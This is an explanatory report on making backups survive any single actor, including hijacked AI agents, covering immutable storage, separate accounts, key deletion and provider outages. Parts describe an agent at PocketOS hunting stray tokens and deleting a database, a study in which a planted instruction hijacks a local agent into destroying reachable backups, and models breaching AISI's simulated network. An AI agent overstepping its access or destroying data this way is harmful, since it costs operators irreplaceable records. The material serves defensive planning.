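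The backups also omit users and roles, which belong to the account rather than the database, and they silently skip temporary kinds of table. A company that had lost its account could therefore have its tables intact but no record of who should have access to them. Automatic backups also stop if the owner of the backup set loses certain permissions, so an attacker who couldn't erase existing copies might still prevent new ones. NCSC recommends alerts when backups stop, and these need to reach somebody even if the organisation's own systems are down.

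| | S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Google Cloud Bucket Lock | Snowflake retention lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it locks | One version of a file | Every object in the bucket, including older ones | A set of backups of a table, schema or database |
| Can an administrator shorten the period? | No | No | No |
| Where the data is | Wherever the customer uploads a copy | Wherever the customer uploads a copy | In files that the live tables may also use |

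The evidence for these features is mainly the providers' own documentation. AWS and Snowflake also cite assessments against American financial record-keeping rules by an outside firm, Cohasset Associates, which did Snowflake's at the company's request. These assessments give some support to the claim that the locks work as described, but a record-keeping assessment is different from a test in which a skilled intruder tries to bypass the lock with an administrator's credentials.

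### Putting the tier under separate authority

A lock stops people from deleting old copies, but someone who controls the account can still read them, block everyone else's access or cancel the schedule for new ones. So the tier also needs its own account, with its own administrators and sign-in system.

In a blog post promoting its backup service, AWS writes that backup systems commonly share an authentication boundary with production, so one stolen credential can affect both. Government agencies with nothing to sell give the same advice. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says that backup servers must not belong to the production Windows domain, the system that manages staff sign-ins on many company networks. It recommends named administrator accounts used only for backups, and separate roles for daily work and for changing the backup policy. It also recommends a script or physical switch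 that can isolate the backup network during an attack.

If a separate account's administrator can delete everything in it, the risk of deletion has only moved to that account. ANSSI treats backup operators as highly privileged administrators because they can often read data from across the whole organisation. The first level of the Australian model only prevents unprivileged accounts from modifying or deleting backups. The third and highest level, as worded in The Art of Service's *ACSC Essential Eight BACKUP-ML3*, also prevents backup administrators from doing so until the retention period ends, which is roughly what compliance mode provides.

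NCSC's advice to refuse destructive requests also applies to machine accounts, including those of backup programs, security scanners and monitoring tools, which are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as administrators. If a customer needs to delete something early, they and the provider use a channel they agreed on beforehand, so an attacker would have to compromise a second system.

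The lock also helps the example company whose platform administrator and backup operator could together destroy every copy. If the company puts the operator's daily backups in compliance mode, the two cannot delete them before their retention dates, even by combining their permissions. The company still has to check for indirect ways to destroy the backups, such as closing the account or deleting the encryption key.

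### Adding copies without being able to remove them

The tier has to accept new copies, and whatever writes them is exposed to production. One solution is an append-only path, which accepts new backups but rejects requests to delete or overwrite existing ones. *Security considerations in append-only mode*, from the manual for the open-source backup program rustic, describes a storage server that works this way.

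The *Threat Model* for rustic describes what an attacker could still do after taking over a machine with append-only access. The attacker couldn't delete or change old backups, so the organisation could restore a copy from before the break-in. But the attacker could capture the backup password, read past and future backups, and fill new ones with rubbish.

An attacker who lacks permission to delete backups may also be able to make a trusted clean-up job delete them. Suppose the job runs every night and keeps the 30 most recent backups. If the attacker adds 30 empty backups in an hour, the job will delete every genuine backup that night. *Removing backup snapshots*, in the manual for the related program restic, also warns users to be careful when combining append-only storage with automatic clean-up.

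The usual solution is to delete backups by age. rustic recommends an option that keeps every backup made within a chosen period, and NCSC likewise advises keeping backups for a fixed time rather than a fixed number of them. With a compliance lock, even a badly configured clean-up job couldn't permanently remove a genuine backup before its lock expires.

The tier can also fetch its own copies. In the more common "push" arrangement, production sends its backups to the store and must hold a credential for it. In a "pull" arrangement, the backup server connects to production, reads the data and saves it, so production needs no credential for the store. An agent that searches a production machine for stray tokens, as the one at PocketOS did, would find none that give access to the tier. ANSSI recommends the pull arrangement and says that only the backup servers should be able to reach the storage.

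Pulling requires the backup server to have access to every system it copies. If that access includes permission to make changes, an attacker who takes over the backup server could destroy the production systems and might then attack the copies, so the access should be read-only. An append-only push is probably more practical for machines that are often switched off or away from the office network, such as staff laptops.

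### Keeping one copy offline

ANSSI considers offline backup more robust than online WORM storage, and still regards magnetic tape as the most effective offline medium. The strength of a WORM product depends on how its maker enforces the lock. The lock may be in application code or in the disk itself, and customers can't easily inspect either, whereas a tape on a shelf can't be erased by a command. ANSSI's view is expert judgement rather than a measured comparison, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

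Tape is also slow, and somebody has to handle it. ANSSI accepts a compromise in which an organisation makes frequent backups to WORM storage and less frequent ones offline. For example, a firm might lock a copy in the cloud every night and write a tape every Sunday. If it had to rely on the tape alone, it could lose up to a week of records.

Schools without a tape drive can follow a simpler rule from Britain's Department for Education by digitally disconnecting cloud backups when they are not in use and giving them separate usernames and passwords.

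### Getting back in after the main account is gone

An attacker who can't delete the backups may try to lock the owner out instead. NCSC therefore wants customers to have a way into the backup service that works even if every company account and computer is unavailable. The simplest is a passphrase that the customer and the provider agree on in advance. The customer keeps it on paper and reads it out over the phone.

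AWS has a more elaborate version, which it calls a logically air-gapped vault. An air gap normally means that a system is physically disconnected, but this vault stays online and relies on access rules, so it is not an offline copy in ANSSI's sense. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* explains that the vault is always in compliance mode, with a minimum retention period of at least seven days. The backups are stored in an account owned by AWS, which by default also holds the encryption key. The customer's administrators therefore have no direct control over either, but the customer depends on AWS for both.

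Without further preparation, a customer who lost the account that owns the vault would have to ask AWS's support staff for help getting back in. Multi-party approval, which AWS (2025) announced that June, provides another way. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes the procedure:

1. An administrator creates a second AWS organisation, meaning a group of accounts under common management, and gives it its own sign-in system.
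2. In this recovery organisation, the administrator appoints a team of approvers and sets how many must agree to a request.
3. The administrator shares the team with the account that owns the vault, and the vault's owner links the two.
4. If the main account becomes inaccessible, somebody in a recovery account asks for access to the vault. AWS emails the approvers, who answer through a separate portal.
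5. When enough of them agree, AWS gives the recovery account a "restore access vault". This shows the backups but contains no data that anyone could change or delete.
6. Staff restore the backups through the recovery account.

This use of dual authorization avoids much of the danger in approving deletions. Approvers who don't check a request carefully may let the wrong person read the company's data, which could be very serious, but they can't erase the last copy. If three of five members must approve, the team can still act when two are on holiday or have lost their phones, and no two members can open the vault by themselves.

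The vault owner can't remove the team from the vault without the team's approval, so an intruder in the main account can't easily block this route in advance. Whoever manages the team's membership is still powerful, so the company needs to include that person in the single-actor test. AWS says each user should have only one of the requester, administrator and approver roles. A company that gives the same three people administrator rights in both organisations gains very little from having the second one.

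AWS stores approval teams only in its US East region in northern Virginia, so a vault elsewhere that uses an approval team depends on that region. An outage in Virginia could therefore delay a restore in Frankfurt. AWS charges nothing extra for the approval feature, so the cost comes mostly from storage and from running a second organisation.

### When an agent attacked its own backups

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested whether backups survive when an agent attacks them. They studied agents that run on a user's own machine and keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files. Such an agent must be able to edit some of these files to do its job. If a planted instruction hijacks the agent, it can also corrupt those files using its legitimate permissions.

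For the recovery test, the researchers took a snapshot of the files left by an agent's session, added one legitimate change, ran an attack and then tried to restore the snapshot. They kept the backup either in storage owned by the agent's own user account on the machine or in storage under a separate, protected account. The attack either corrupted only the agent's files or also tried to destroy any backup within reach.

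| Location of the backup | Attack on the agent's files only | Attack that also tried to destroy backups |
|---|---|---|
| Storage under the agent's own user account | Restored | Backup lost; restore failed |
| Storage under a separate, protected account | Restored | Restored |

The researchers then ran eight attacks against protected storage, varying the kind of file and the way it was damaged. All eight restores brought back identical files and passed a separate check that they worked, but any legitimate changes made since the snapshot were lost. The researchers did not repeat these eight attacks with reachable backups, so the comparison between the two kinds of storage is based only on the four cases in the table.

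Reachability decided the result in those four cases. Recovery failed only when the attacker tried to destroy the backup and had permission to do so. The reachable backup itself worked, since it restored the files after the attack that left it alone, and the restore procedure was also sound. Chen and colleagues also conclude that what matters is whether the compromised principal can reach the recovery copies. The agent could reach the backups attached to PocketOS's volume in the same way.

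This experiment is a demonstration and doesn't measure how often backups survive. If an operating system enforces its permissions, an agent without permission to delete a file can't delete it, so repeating the test would probably give the same result. The test used small files and one kind of agent under Linux. The researchers also assumed that the attacker did not control the backup system, so they did not test what happens when someone steals a backup administrator's credential. Separate storage protects the copies from production, but a compliance lock would be needed to protect them from a backup administrator.

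Another part of the study helps explain why backups are easier to protect than live data. The researchers tried six ways of changing or removing an agent's memory file. Making the file read-only and owned by the root user stopped four of them, but the agent could still delete the file or replace it with another, because it controlled the folder. Three stronger controls blocked all six, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved. That is a serious problem for a memory file, which the agent needs to edit, but hardly a problem for a backup, because no ordinary task involves editing an existing backup.

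The folder problem also arises in the cloud, where locking a file would give little protection if somebody could delete the bucket containing it. Google therefore refuses to delete a locked bucket with unexpired objects, and Snowflake protects the schema, database and account that contain a locked backup.

Experiments like this one appear rare. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of research on attacks against AI agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature, of which only 2 were recovery measures. Most of the case for protected tiers therefore comes from older experience with ransomware and careless administrators. That experience should carry over reasonably well, since the storage service blocks a locked-out agent the same way it blocks anyone else.

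### What European financial rules require

Article 12 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to write backup policies that specify which data they back up and how often, based on how critical or confidential the data is. This resembles the rule for choosing what goes into the tier, although DORA leaves each firm to decide what counts as critical.

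DORA's segregation rule applies when a firm restores backup data using its own systems. Those systems must be "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT system", securely protected against unauthorised access and corruption, and able to allow timely restoration. Somebody asked EIOPA, the European insurance regulator, whether the "source" was the live system or the place where the backup is stored. In *DORA038*, EIOPA acknowledged that DORA doesn't define the term and answered that firms should restore on systems "not directly connected with the main one".

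ANSSI warns that backups made after a break-in may contain the attacker's software, so a firm that restores straight into its live network could let the attacker back in. Restoring to a separate system first lets staff scan the data and check the settings before reconnecting anything. Article 12 also requires data integrity checks during recovery.

However, Article 12 doesn't mention immutable storage, offline copies or approval by several people. DORA deals with access rights in a different article, but a bank could meet Article 12's requirement to restore onto segregated systems and still let one administrator delete every backup. The article's strictest rule requires central securities depositories, which keep the official records of who owns shares and bonds, to have a second processing site far enough away to have "a distinct risk profile". That should protect them from a fire or flood,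 but the same administrator might have full control of both sites.

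## What can still destroy a locked backup?

Suppose an online shop has built a protected tier. Every night a backup server copies the orders database to a separate AWS account, where compliance mode locks each copy for a year, even against the root user. The shop could still fail the single-actor test, because the copies are useless without an open account, a key to decrypt them, a way to sign in and an intact data centre. One party may control any of these alone, and that party may be the cloud provider.

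### Closing the account around the backup

According to AWS's documentation, the only way to delete a file under a compliance lock before the lock expires is to close the account that holds it. AWS keeps a closed account's contents for 90 days, during which the owner can access them only by reopening the account. AWS then deletes them, even if their locks have years left.

Only the root user can close a standalone AWS account, through the web console and after typing the account number. An account that belongs to an AWS organisation is easier to close, because an administrator of the organisation's management account can do it from the console or with a script. Moving backups to a separate account in the same organisation may therefore leave both accounts under one person's control. AWS limits closures to 10% of an organisation's member accounts in any 30 days, but it always allows at least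 ten, so the limit doesn't protect a firm with ten or fewer member accounts.

To reopen an account, the owner has to contact AWS support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of closure. AWS emails confirmation of the closure to the root user's address. If the company registered its web domain through the same account, AWS suspends the domain after up to five days of daily warnings. Email to that domain would presumably stop too, so the root user's address should be at a domain registered elsewhere.

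Google Cloud groups resources into projects, and a single command can shut one down. *Delete and restore projects* says owners have 30 days to restore a project, but Google's file storage service may delete data after 7 days, so a firm that noticed on the tenth day might get its project back with the storage empty. Google emails whoever requested the deletion and any technical contacts the organisation has listed. If a thief made the request and no contacts are listed, nobody else gets the email. An administrator can place a lien on a project, which blocks its deletion until somebody removes the lien.

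An unpaid bill can do similar damage. In *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, Odunsi asked Google's forum for help after turning billing back on and finding no virtual machines. According to the reply, closing a billing account stops every paid service that uses it, and some resources may be deleted and not fully recoverable. So the single-actor test may need to include finance employees with no technical permissions.

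The remedy for all of these is to put the backup account outside the production organisation, with its own owner, payment method and contact addresses.

### Losing the key

A storage lock may not protect the encryption key. Google Cloud links the lock and the key for locked buckets, but elsewhere the key may be easier to destroy than the data.

Suppose the shop's backup of 1 June is locked for a year and its encryption key is in the production account. An intruder in that account schedules the key for deletion the same day. AWS lets the requester choose a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, and the intruder chooses seven. The key stops working almost immediately, and AWS destroys it around 8 June. The backup is still intact, but nobody can read it, and the shop must keep paying to store it for almost a year.

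An administrator who notices in time can cancel the deletion. AWS can raise an alarm when a person or program tries to use a key awaiting deletion, but a key needed only for restoring old backups may go unused for months. An alarm on the deletion request itself, which AWS records in its audit log, is safer.

Google Cloud and Microsoft make it harder to rush a deletion. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives a default delay of 30 days before a key is destroyed, and Google Cloud's *Key version states* adds that nobody can change a key's delay after the key is created. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* describes a soft delete that keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default. Anyone with the right permission can still purge them early, unless the customer has turned on purge protection, which nobody can override, "including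 Microsoft". For closed Azure accounts, Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* gives a wait of 30 to 90 days before permanent deletion.

| Provider | Time to undo an account or project closure | Time to undo a key deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90 days, with any balance paid within 30 | 7 to 30 days, chosen by whoever requests the deletion |
| Google Cloud | 30 days, but stored files may go after 7 | 30 days by default, fixed when the key is created |
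| Microsoft Azure | 30 to 90 days | 90 days by default, guaranteed only with purge protection |

A locked copy is safe only for the shortest period that one principal can trigger, which for the shop is a week rather than a year.

Keeping an offline copy of an encryption key doesn't always make a backup recoverable. AWS lets customers import key material (the secret number itself) that they generated elsewhere. AWS's *Delete imported key material* explains that deleting this material makes the key unusable immediately. The owner can undo this by importing the material again. But if somebody deletes the whole key from AWS's key service and the waiting period for deletion ends, the saved material can't recover data protected by ordinary symmetric encryption, in which the same secret encrypts and decrypts. AWS ties each encrypted item to the particular key that encrypted it, so a new key made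 from the same material won't work.

A shop could keep that printout in its safe for years without finding this out. At least one copy of the data should therefore be encrypted with a key that works without the provider's key service. The shop can then store that key offline and test it by decrypting a backup on a computer with no connection to the cloud account.

### Sharing a sign-in system with production

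Many companies use an identity provider, a central system that verifies people's identities for other systems. This usually improves security because staff have fewer passwords to manage. But if the backup account trusts the same identity provider as production, whoever administers that provider can probably reset a backup administrator's password and sign in as that person.

Such an intruder still couldn't delete a copy in compliance mode, but they could schedule the key for deletion, stop new backups, or close the account if the borrowed identity has that power. Even if the company has split these duties between three people, the identity administrator could act as all three.

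A shared sign-in system can also fail and lock out everyone at once. After Google Cloud restores a deleted project, sign-in connections that rely on it may take one to three days to work fully. A company that needs those connections to reach its backups would have to wait, even though the data is intact.

Giving the protected tier its own sign-in system avoids both problems, as long as its password resets don't go through the company's email, where whoever runs the mail server could intercept them.

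### Stopping new backups and waiting

Each lock lasts for a fixed time, so backups stay protected only if new locked copies keep being made. Suppose a firm makes nightly backups with a 30-day lock, and an intruder switches off the schedule just after the backup of 1 March. The existing copies are still locked at first, but one lock expires each night and no new copy replaces it. By 31 March nothing is locked, and anyone with ordinary permission to delete files can remove every backup.

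The single-actor test has no time limit, so the firm fails it even though nobody could ever delete a locked copy. The same loss could happen without an intruder. If a permission change breaks the backup schedule and a clean-up job deletes backups once they are 30 days old, the job will delete the last copy on the same date, without anyone having decided to delete it.

Backups can also keep arriving but be useless. In asymmetric encryption, a public key encrypts data and a separate private key decrypts it. A backup program may hold a copy of the public key outside the provider's key service. AWS warns that if somebody deletes the private key, the program can go on encrypting "without warning or error", although nobody will ever be able to decrypt the results. The firm would still see a new file of about the right size every night, and AWS's alarms can't detect that the public key is still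 in use because the encryption happens outside AWS.

An alert should therefore go off when the newest *readable* backup is more than, say, two days old. It has to come from a system that production can't change, because an intruder who can stop the schedule would also want to silence the alert. The clean-up job should never delete the newest few copies, however old they are. When the alert goes off, an administrator can extend the locks on the remaining copies, which compliance mode allows. The retention period also has to be longer than a loss might go unnoticed. Google found some corruption only after weeks or months, so a 30-day lock is probably too short for records people seldom look at.

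### Losing the building

A storage lock does not protect a backup from water damage. On 25 April 2023, a water leak began above part of a data centre in Google's Paris region, and 45 minutes later engineers were warned that it could seriously affect a cluster of servers. Google Cloud's *Service Health* reports that the incident also made some cloud console pages and operations unavailable worldwide. Google fixed this wider problem about eleven hours after the leak began by removing the Paris control plane from the set of visible regions. A customer with an intact copy in another country might therefore have had trouble managing it that night.

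In July 2026 a cooling failure in one zone in the Netherlands interrupted three of Google's services for almost 15 hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Failures like this usually delay a restore, while a fire or flood could destroy the copies. The remedy is a second copy far enough away that the same event can't reach both, ideally one that staff can use without the first site's control plane. Distance does not help when a command from the provider reaches both sites, as happened to UniSuper in 2024.

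### How Google deleted UniSuper's private cloud

In April 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, had more than 647,000 members and over $135 billion under investment. It ran many of its systems on a Google Cloud service that gives a customer a private cloud of machines for running VMware's virtual servers. On 29 April, members could not log in (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024).

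Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's operators set up one of UniSuper's private clouds with an internal tool and left one field blank. Nobody knew that the tool would then assign a fixed one-year term, with automatic deletion at the end. When the year was up, Google's system deleted the private cloud without warning, because Google only notified customers of deletions they had requested themselves.

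Google writes that its operators followed internal control protocols and that its services have strong safeguards, including soft delete, advance notice and human involvement "as appropriate". Both may be true, but the safeguards evidently did not cover this deletion. Google has since retired the tool, corrected the behaviour and checked every other private cloud for the same problem.

UniSuper's and Google's accounts of the recovery differ. In a joint statement of 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicate systems in two geographies, that the deletion affected both, and that backups with "an additional service provider" had minimised the loss. On 24 May, Google described a private cloud across two zones of a single region. It credited the recovery to backups in its own storage service in that region and to third-party backup software, and didn't mention copies at another cloud provider.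 UniSuper has since added a note to its statement saying that Google's account builds on and clarifies it.

UniSuper's useful backups seem to have survived because they were outside what Google deleted. They were still in the same region at the same provider, so this case doesn't show that they would have survived the closure of UniSuper's whole account. Commentators often cite UniSuper as proof that a second cloud provider makes recovery possible, but that conclusion has less support. IT Brew (2024), for instance, quotes an expert who drew it before Google's fuller explanation appeared. UniSuper may well have had copies elsewhere too, or the "additional service provider" may have been the supplier of the backup software.

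Recovery was slow even with good backups. Teams from both companies worked around the clock to rebuild the network, the security settings and hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. UniSuper announced on its website that services were fully restored on 15 May, 16 days after the outage began.

### How Google suspended Railway's account

Railway, which had hosted PocketOS's deleted database, lost access to its own provider, Google Cloud, less than a month after the deletion. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account and many others at about 22:20 UTC on 19 May 2026. Google did not contact customers beforehand.

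Railway filed an urgent ticket and had access to the account again by 22:29. But all its servers there had stopped, and its disks were inaccessible. The last disks came back at 23:54, the network at around 01:30 and the customer dashboard at 02:55. The outage lasted about eight hours, although the account was suspended for about nine minutes.

Railway also ran customers' software on AWS and on its own hardware, and those machines kept running. But the servers that direct visitors to them got their routes from a control plane hosted on Google Cloud. These servers had stored a copy of the routes, and when it began to expire at 22:35, the healthy machines became unreachable too. At the worst point, visitors could not reach any customer's software in any region. Later that night GitHub, which many Railway users sign in through, began limiting the many repeated requests from Railway, which temporarily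 blocked some logins and new releases.

Khanduri and De Arkland mention no lost customer data. But customers who relied only on backups in Railway's dashboard could not have opened it to restore anything for about four and a half hours, and they had no way of knowing how long the outage would last. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension, so the only account of its cause is Railway's. Railway accepted responsibility for the design and plans to spread its database across AWS and its own hardware, stop depending on routes from Google Cloud, and keep Google's services only as a fallback.

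### What a second provider changes, and what it costs

The single-actor test needs a row for the provider, because its staff and automation can delete or suspend things that no customer can. This can happen for ordinary reasons. Google Cloud notes that it can issue deletion requests automatically, for instance when a customer ends the relationship. If one provider holds every copy, it can destroy them all on its own, however many people the customer involves. If a second provider also holds a copy, destroying them all takes at least two actors.

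UniSuper's local backups worked, so such a copy would only have been extra protection, but it could have been decisive if Google had deleted the whole account. It probably wouldn't have shortened the 16 days by much, because most of the work was rebuilding the systems around the data. To recover much faster, UniSuper would have needed a standby environment elsewhere, which costs far more than a stored copy.

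Railway went down even though it used several providers, because they all depended on one control plane. A spare copy of its data would not have kept its service running, but it would have been more useful to Railway's customers, who could have started again elsewhere. InfoQ quotes one customer that made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud the next day.

Storage can be fairly cheap. Suppose a firm has a 2-terabyte database, sends a full copy to a second provider every week and keeps five copies. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month and sending data out of the first provider costs 9 cents per gigabyte, the firm pays about $200 a month for storage and $780 for transfer. If only 5% of the data changes each week and the firm sends just those changes, transfer costs about $39 a month. These are round, illustrative prices, and actual prices vary by provider and region.

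The larger burden is likely to be staff time, because somebody has to learn the second provider's access rules, keep the copies running and practise restoring from them. A second copy also gives thieves another place to steal the firm's data from, and it adds little protection if one administrator, credential or key still controls both copies. A small business could get much of the benefit from an encrypted disk that it updates weekly and keeps in a safe.

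### What a capable intruder changes

All of these remedies except the offline disk rely on software to reject a request, so they are only as strong as that software. AI models have become much better at finding weaknesses in software.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

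The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and advice from NCSC. The network had separate Windows sign-in systems for its corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its machines, and nobody had planted a way in. The models started without login credentials and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research network. They did so without human help, by designing experiments and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

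AISI stated several conditions that made this easier than a real attack:

- The models' usual safeguards against helping with attacks were off.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- One Windows feature that protects credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches released since September 2026.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, which AISI had not intended.

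The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. But the models were at a disadvantage too, because they had no internet access and no human to steer them. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Haigh expects openly available models to have comparable abilities during 2027.

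For backups, the result matters most for separate sign-in systems. The models were seeking an administrator's credential in a network with its own sign-in system, and they got in despite that separation. Separation is still useful, because 15 hours of suspicious activity gives a watchful team time to respond. But an organisation should not assume that an intruder who controls production will never gain control of a separately administered backup account.

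The test included no cloud storage locks, so it provides no direct evidence about whether a model could defeat one. A compliance lock would still block an intruder who had every credential the customer owns. To get past it, the intruder would have to find a flaw in the provider's systems or take over the accounts of the provider's staff. This should be much harder than breaking into a small simulated company, but nobody outside the providers can measure how much harder, and the cost of looking for such flaws is falling.

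No request can reach an offline copy, such as a tape on a shelf, while it is disconnected, however skilled the sender. But a patient intruder could corrupt the data for weeks before staff write it to tape, which is a reason to keep some older tapes. Anyone with the key to the cupboard could also destroy the tapes inside, so it is safer to keep two tapes in separate places, each looked after by a different person, than to keep both on one shelf.

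### Who controls each dependency

| Dependency | Who may control it alone | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An open cloud account | The root user, or an administrator of the management account | Put the backup account outside the production organisation, under a different owner |
| Paid bills | Whoever manages the billing account | Use a separate payment method and send overdue notices to two people |
| The encryption key | The key administrator | Hold keys apart from production, set an alarm on deletion requests, and keep one copy whose key works without the provider |
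| The sign-in system | The identity administrator | Give the tier its own sign-in system, with password recovery outside the company's email |
| Locks that have not expired | Whoever sets retention, or an automatic clean-up job | Set retention longer than the slowest likely discovery, and never automatically delete the newest copies |
| New backups that arrive and can be read | Whoever runs the schedule or the key | Send an alert from outside production when the newest readable copy is too old |
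| The building | No one; a single fire or flood is enough | Keep a copy at a distant site that works without the first |
| The cloud provider | The provider's staff and automation | Keep a copy offline or with a second provider, with separate administrators and keys |
| The software that enforces the lock | Anyone who finds and exploits a serious flaw in it | Keep an offline copy |

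## Which controls should not yield to the speed of automation?

Most remedies for the weaknesses around a locked backup add a delay, require a second person or block the action outright. An organisation that applied one of these to everything an agent does would lose most of the benefit of having the agent. It needs to choose the few actions for which a control stays in place however urgent the task seems, and let the agent do the rest at full speed.

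### A rule for choosing

A control costs something whenever it holds up a legitimate request, and saves something whenever it stops a wrong one. Suppose people and agents have good reason to take an action n times a year, and the control costs c each time. Suppose also that w wrong requests a year would otherwise succeed, that each does damage L, and that the organisation could avoid or repair a share s of that damage anyway. The control is worth having when:

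w × (1 − s) × L > n × c

A control should be fixed when the action it guards cannot be undone, finishes before anybody can react, would cause a severe loss, and is rarely needed for legitimate reasons. Either of the first two conditions puts s close to 0, the third makes L large, and the fourth makes n small.

The hardest number to find is w, because we can't tell from published incidents how often agents make destructive requests. This uncertainty hardly matters in extreme cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company legitimately deletes the key to its backups once a year. If delaying that deletion costs $500 and a wrongful deletion would cause an irreparable loss of $5 million, the control pays for itself even if a wrong request comes only once in 10,000 years. Now suppose the company releases new code 5,000 times a year and a compulsory wait costs $20 each time, or $100,000 in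 total. If a bad release does $10,000 of damage and quickly returning to the old version avoids 90% of it, the wait would have to stop more than 100 bad releases a year to be worthwhile.

A fixed control also has to be enforced so that the person running the agent cannot switch it off, because otherwise someone under pressure to meet a deadline eventually will.

### Ten actions, sorted

An organisation can treat an action as free, delayed, approved or forbidden. An agent may take a free action without asking. A delayed action takes effect at once but becomes irreversible only after a set time, as with a soft delete. An approved action must wait for one person's consent, or two people's under dual authorization. Nobody can take a forbidden action until a date passes or circumstances change.

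| Action | Can the organisation undo it? | Worst likely loss | Legitimate need | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a server's log | Nothing to undo | Small | Constant | Free |
| Deploy new code | Yes, by redeploying the old version | Moderate | Many times a day | Free |
| Restart servers | Yes | Small for one server, large for all | Daily | Free, up to a cap |
| Drop a table from the live database | Only from a backup, without the newest records | Severe | Monthly | Delayed |
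| Delete a disk | Only from a backup | Severe | Weekly | Delayed |
| Email every customer | No | Moderate | Weekly | Approved |
| Grant permissions | Yes, but not what somebody did with them | Severe | Weekly | Approved |
| Delete audit logs early | No | Severe after a break-in | Rare | Approved |
| Delete the key to the backups | No | Total | None while a backup still needs it | Forbidden |
| Shorten the retention of existing locked backups | No, once somebody deletes a copy | Total | Almost none | Forbidden |

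The table has no column for speed because speed barely differs between these actions. An agent can finish any of them in minutes. Speed is also the only condition that an organisation can change, by adding a delay.

The choice between a delay and an approval depends on when the harm happens. Dropping a table does permanent damage only when the storage system erases the data, so a soft delete leaves time to recover. An email does damage when customers read it, and a permission can do damage as soon as somebody has it. Undoing either the next day would be too late, so a person has to approve each one first.

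A company whose key has leaked has good reason to act quickly, but it can disable the key, which is reversible, instead of deleting it. A company may also have good reason to shorten retention for future backup copies. That change can go through approval, as long as existing copies keep their retention dates.

Code deployment can run at the speed of automation only if the old version can be restored. A release that drops a database column needs the same controls as dropping a table, whatever the deployment tool calls it. New code can also keep deleting data long after its release. In Google's experience, the most devastating sudden deletions came from developers who did not know the existing code and were working on programs that delete data in bulk. Google therefore builds soft deletion into the storage service, so that new code can't easily bypass it. An organisation that does this can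 keep deployment fast and still have time to recover what the code deletes.

Lengthening a retention period, disabling a key or withdrawing a permission usually makes a loss less likely, and somebody can reverse it later. An agent can therefore make these changes quickly, even where the opposite change needs approval. In S3's compliance mode, for example, an administrator can extend a lock but not shorten it. Protective changes still need a cap, because an agent that withdrew everyone's permissions at once would shut the company out of its own systems.

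### How long a delay has to be

A delay protects data only if it lasts longer than the time somebody takes to notice the deletion plus the time they take to cancel it:

delay > detection time + response time

Suppose an agent deletes a disk at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. A 48-hour soft delete, such as the one Abdelwahab describes at Railway, would have expired at 18:00 on Sunday. If the team needs another four hours to find the cause and cancel the deletion, the soft-delete period has to be longer than 67 hours. Three days would be just enough for an ordinary weekend, but a week would be too short for an office that closes at 18:00 on 24 December and reopens at 09:00 on 2 January, 207 hours later.

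The organisation can also shorten the time it takes to notice and stop a wrong deletion. If an alarm wakes an engineer within ten minutes, a 48-hour delay is ample, provided the alarm works and the engineer can cancel the deletion from home. It is safer to make the delay long enough for someone to notice the deletion without the alarm, because a broken alarm and a wrong deletion can easily have the same cause.

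The delay may differ between services, and even between individual products within Google Cloud. A company therefore has to check the delay for each service it uses and plan around the shortest one that applies to something irreplaceable.

Backups follow the same arithmetic with one more term. To repair corrupted data, a team needs a copy from before the corruption began, and the last clean copy may already have been nearly one backup interval old at that point. So:

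retention period > detection time + response time + interval between backups

Suppose a fault starts corrupting records on day 0, somebody notices on day 20, and the company keeps backups for 14 days. The oldest copy dates from day 6, so every copy contains the damage. If the company makes backups nightly and needs two days to find and secure a clean one, it has to keep them for more than 23 days. With weekly backups, it has to keep them for more than 29 days, so a 30-day retention period leaves almost no margin.

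Soft-delete delays are commonly 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. Google sees little case for a longer delay because, according to its records, most of its account hijackings and data integrity problems come to light within 60 days. This seems reasonable for soft deletion, but Google's engineers found some slow corruption only after months. Protected backups have to cover those cases, so they need a longer retention period.

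A loss at Google Music in 2012 shows how a soft-delete period could end before anyone knows the extent of the damage. On 6 February, Google first ran a redesigned program for removing songs that users had deleted. On 6 March, a user complained that the player was skipping tracks. Two days later, engineers worked out that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users. For the earliest deletions, a 15-day soft delete would have expired two weeks before the complaint, and a 30-day one would have expired on 7 March, the day before engineers knew the scale of the problem.

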